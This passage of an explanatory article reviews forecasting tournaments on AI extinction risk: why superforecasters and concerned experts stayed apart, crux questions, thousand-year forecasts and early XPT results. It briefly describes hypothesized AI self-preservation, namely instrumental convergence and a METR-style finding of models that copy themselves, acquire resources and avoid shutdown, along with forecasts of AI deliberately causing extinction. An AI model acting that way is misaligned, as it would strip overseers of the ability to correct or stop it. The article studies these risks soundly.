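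The model fits the best predictors less well. It implies that people whose own forecasts lie between the two groups' medians have the lowest total error, so the best predictors of forecasts about AI extinction by 2100 should have given forecasts of 0.38% to 3% themselves. The actual top fifths had median forecasts of 0.088% and 0.24%, both below that range. In Hadshar's comparison, the best-scoring experts fall between the two medians in four of the six rows. The best-scoring superforecasters are below both medians in five rows and at the lower one in the sixth.

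The mismatch doesn't refute projection, partly because the samples are small and partly because participants would have combined projection with what they knew. A superforecaster who put the risk at 0.088% and thought AI experts would put it 34 times as high would have predicted the experts' 3% almost exactly. But projection alone would not have given the superforecaster such an accurate idea of the experts' views.

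Participants' individual guesses would be better evidence than their scores of whether they projected their own views onto others. If they did, people with higher forecasts should have guessed higher for everyone else, even within a single group, and the least worried superforecasters should have guessed too low for both groups. If those superforecasters guessed accurately instead, projection could not explain their good scores.

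## Why the disagreement lasted, and what later tests found

Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, recalls that the organisers expected the two groups to update on each other's beliefs as they argued and end up with similar probabilities. When this didn't happen, several participants blamed poor communication. If they were right, a better-run debate should have brought the groups together.

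### Participants' explanations

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote two of these participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Damien Laird noticed fewer comments and chat messages as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common worry, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could see recent AI advances as hype. He was unprepared to argue with them.

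Others offered explanations in online discussions of the results. One pointed out that superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, and that by then the organisers no longer required forum activity, as they had in the first team stage. The same person thought other causes mattered more, and wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Another participant remembered many conversations in which both people changed their minds, but none in a written comment thread.

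Some also thought the other participants knew little. McCluskey saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. A participant who doubted the risk complained that most of the worried people understood the subject only superficially and had ignored serious criticism of their arguments. Another participant, whom the organisers had apparently counted as a superforecaster, said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. A biology expert admitted copying everyone else's forecasts on AI, which would make a group look more united without anyone being persuaded.

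These are the recollections of a handful of people out of 169, and people with complaints may be the likeliest to write about them.

Outside reviewers focused on the analysis. The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes evaluations of research, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*. It later used an AI model to compare the reviews with the published article. The comparison indicated that the article adopted some suggestions but left out several major ones, including a request for more statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or the model might be wrong. More analysis could test the participants' complaints. For example, if fading effort kept the groups apart, the teams that kept talking should have converged more than those that stopped.

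### Distant feedback

In their journal article, Karger and colleagues suggest that as the risk of embarrassing feedback falls, people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, so four months of reading can leave both sides as confident as before. Tetlock gave a similar psychological explanation for bold long-range forecasts in his earlier tournaments.

The article's evidence is that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts only over the long range and overestimated other people's forecasts. But an unbiased person could show the first pattern too, because somebody who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The proponents could have overestimated other people's forecasts by assuming that others shared their views. If a long wait for feedback weakens everyone's judgement, the sceptics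 should show a similar effect, but the evidence in the article's abstract concerns only the proponents.

Karger and colleagues also say that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants were careful Bayesians, but that depends on the participants' priors. Bayesians with different priors can stay far apart when they see little new evidence, and a debate about 2100 consists mostly of arguments that many participants already know.

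The disagreement may have lasted because forecasters had little fear of being embarrassed by their long-range forecasts. This explanation would be less convincing if groups stayed just as far apart on disputed questions that resolve within weeks. An experimenter could also test it by telling a random half of forecasters that judges would soon grade their reasoning about 2100 in public. If that half searched for evidence no more fairly and converged no more than the rest, a lack of fear of embarrassment would not explain the disagreement. Evidence that people readily revise their long-range forecasts when news goes against them would also weaken the explanation.

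### A closer debate in 2023

In April and May 2023, the institute brought 22 people together for eight weeks to argue only about AI. Eleven were "sceptics" from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. The sceptics had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and most had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of them.

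The new design addressed most of the complaints about the XPT. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group, usually with a moderator present, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics read essays on the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with specialists from organisations including DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

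Participants forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were beginning to respond. There was no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the debate, so we can't tell how much of the fall the debate caused.

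Those three people also count slightly against the confirming-evidence explanation, since they accepted news that made their own side's case look weaker.

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the two sides understood each other by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Each side's summary of the other's arguments mostly matched the arguments the other side gave. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many separate failures, that killing everybody would be hard, and that the case for high risk was mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain that AI was improving quickly and that nobody knew how to align it reliably with human goals. They also knew about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same useful things, such as resources and protection from being switched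 off.

The summaries did not fully match the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues list six main arguments from the sceptics. Their list of the concerned group's summaries has no clear counterpart to two of them: that 2100 is too soon, and that there is little evidence AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people. The sceptics' summaries leave out the concerned group's point that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, described this as a common difference between the two sides' reasoning. If extinction requires four independent failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. If survival requires four independent successes, each with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 94%. Two people who know the same arguments could therefore give very different forecasts if one treats survival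 as the default and the other treats extinction as the default.

### Questions that might have settled it

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, which were questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers collected forecasts on more than 30 of them. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers then calculated how much the answer should narrow the gap between each sceptic and each concerned participant.

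The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants under the aliases Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22.2%. If it happened, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. Otherwise Blake would go to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%. In percentage points, their expected gap after learning the answer is

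$$0.222\,(30.5-0.22) + 0.778\,(19.4-0.196) \approx 21.7.$$

That is about one point less than their current gap of 22.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%, because they calculate the percentage on a logarithmic scale. The reduction would come from Yael, who would become less worried if METR found nothing. If METR did find these abilities, their gap would widen in percentage points.

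The figure is small partly because of how it is calculated. Each person's current forecast is a weighted average of what they would forecast if the event happened and if it didn't. If Blake and Yael gave the event the same probability, the expected gap would equal their present gap, however alarming the event was. A crux can therefore narrow the expected gap in percentage points only if people disagree about how likely it is.

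The answer to a near-term question could, in principle, greatly narrow a disagreement about long-term risk. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove almost all their disagreement. No near-term question came close to doing this for the typical pair of participants, although the METR question would resolve about 23% of the disagreement between one sceptic and one concerned participant. The researchers did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, which might change their forecasts more.

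Some of the most informative questions were about whether other people would change their minds. For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, one of the most informative was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. Learning that they had would not change the median sceptic's forecast at all. A sceptic with the alias Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Gus might understand their views well and still see no reason to follow them.

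### A thousand-year horizon

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table gives each group's median forecast.

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100** | 20% | 0.12% |
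| **At least one of the wider set of bad outcomes** | | |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' three periods add up to more than 30% because medians need not add up.)

Widening the set of outcomes while keeping the date at 2100 cut the ratio between the groups' forecasts from 167 to under 5, but increased the difference from about 20 percentage points to 27. Extending the date to 3023 then reduced both, to a ratio of 1.3 and a difference of 10 points. So a large part of the original disagreement was specifically about extinction and permanent collapse, and another part was about timing.

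Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median forecast of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robotics would lag behind, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems widely.

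The two groups agree less about the next thousand years than their totals of 40% and 30% suggest. Someone who mainly fears extinction and someone who mainly fears a long decline in well-being could give the same total while expecting very different futures. For 2100, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher chance of a severe drop in well-being through human misuse of AI, at 4% against the concerned group's 2%.

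### What critics can reply

Participants spent weeks explaining their views to each other and could repeat the other side's main arguments, but they barely converged, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason the disagreement lasted. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he saw no evidence that the two sides would have agreed after 1,000 hours, though he left readers to judge the quality of the debate.

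The institute's choice of participants is open to criticism. It chose sceptics whose XPT forecasts were still below 1%, which excluded anyone the first tournament had persuaded to go much higher. These sceptics were not unusual among superforecasters, whose median XPT forecast was 0.38%, but the selection still favoured people who had heard the arguments and rejected them. The concerned group was also far more worried than the XPT's AI experts had been. Its members may have been better advocates than those experts, but they were probably also harder to persuade.

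The test of understanding was also fairly easy, because naming an argument is easier than knowing how much weight someone puts on it. Morris had suggested "ideological Turing tests", in which people try to write the other side's case so well that a reader can't tell they don't believe it. The researchers compared the summaries themselves, and blind judges would have made the 2023 result more convincing. Three of the 11 concerned participants and one of the 11 sceptics were still dissatisfied with how well the other group understood them.

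Some evidence from outside the study suggests that ignorance contributes to disagreement about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas of this kind. Teaching those experts the concepts might change some minds. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks, so their concern could explain their familiarity. The sceptics in the 2023 study, however, knew about instrumental convergence, and many considered it possible but unproven.

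A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement raised a different objection, that the study's focus on extinction was potentially misleading. This reader mostly agreed with the concerned group but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome from AI. The table supports part of this complaint, since widening the question greatly reduced the ratio between the groups' forecasts.

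### The first 38 results

In September 2025, the institute published its first check of the XPT's forecasts against real outcomes. Answers were available for 38 of 172 questions (a count that presumably treats different dates as separate questions). Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

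The experts did better on AI, however. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
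| Mathematical Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', but they aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models led to all of them. The Olympiad result alone is less than four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'.

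The experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters' because the experts expected faster change. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, but the experts overestimated it by more.

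Accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks do not show that the experts are right about extinction. In the 2023 study, participants on both sides said that many measures of AI progress would barely change their forecasts of catastrophe. A sceptic who already expected powerful AI by 2100 could accept that it was arriving early and still doubt that it would kill everyone. Faster progress does weaken the case of sceptics who relied on AI developing slowly.

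The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. This is a little surprising, because simple rules that predicted no change, or a continuation of the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters. Questions like these might be expected to favour people who think the world changes slowly, and so to make those with low estimates of catastrophe look more accurate. But 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill, and noise would hide a weak correlation.

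A more direct test of reciprocal scoring would compare how well people predicted each other's forecasts with how well they predicted these 38 outcomes. The institute's published summary does not include that comparison.

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.
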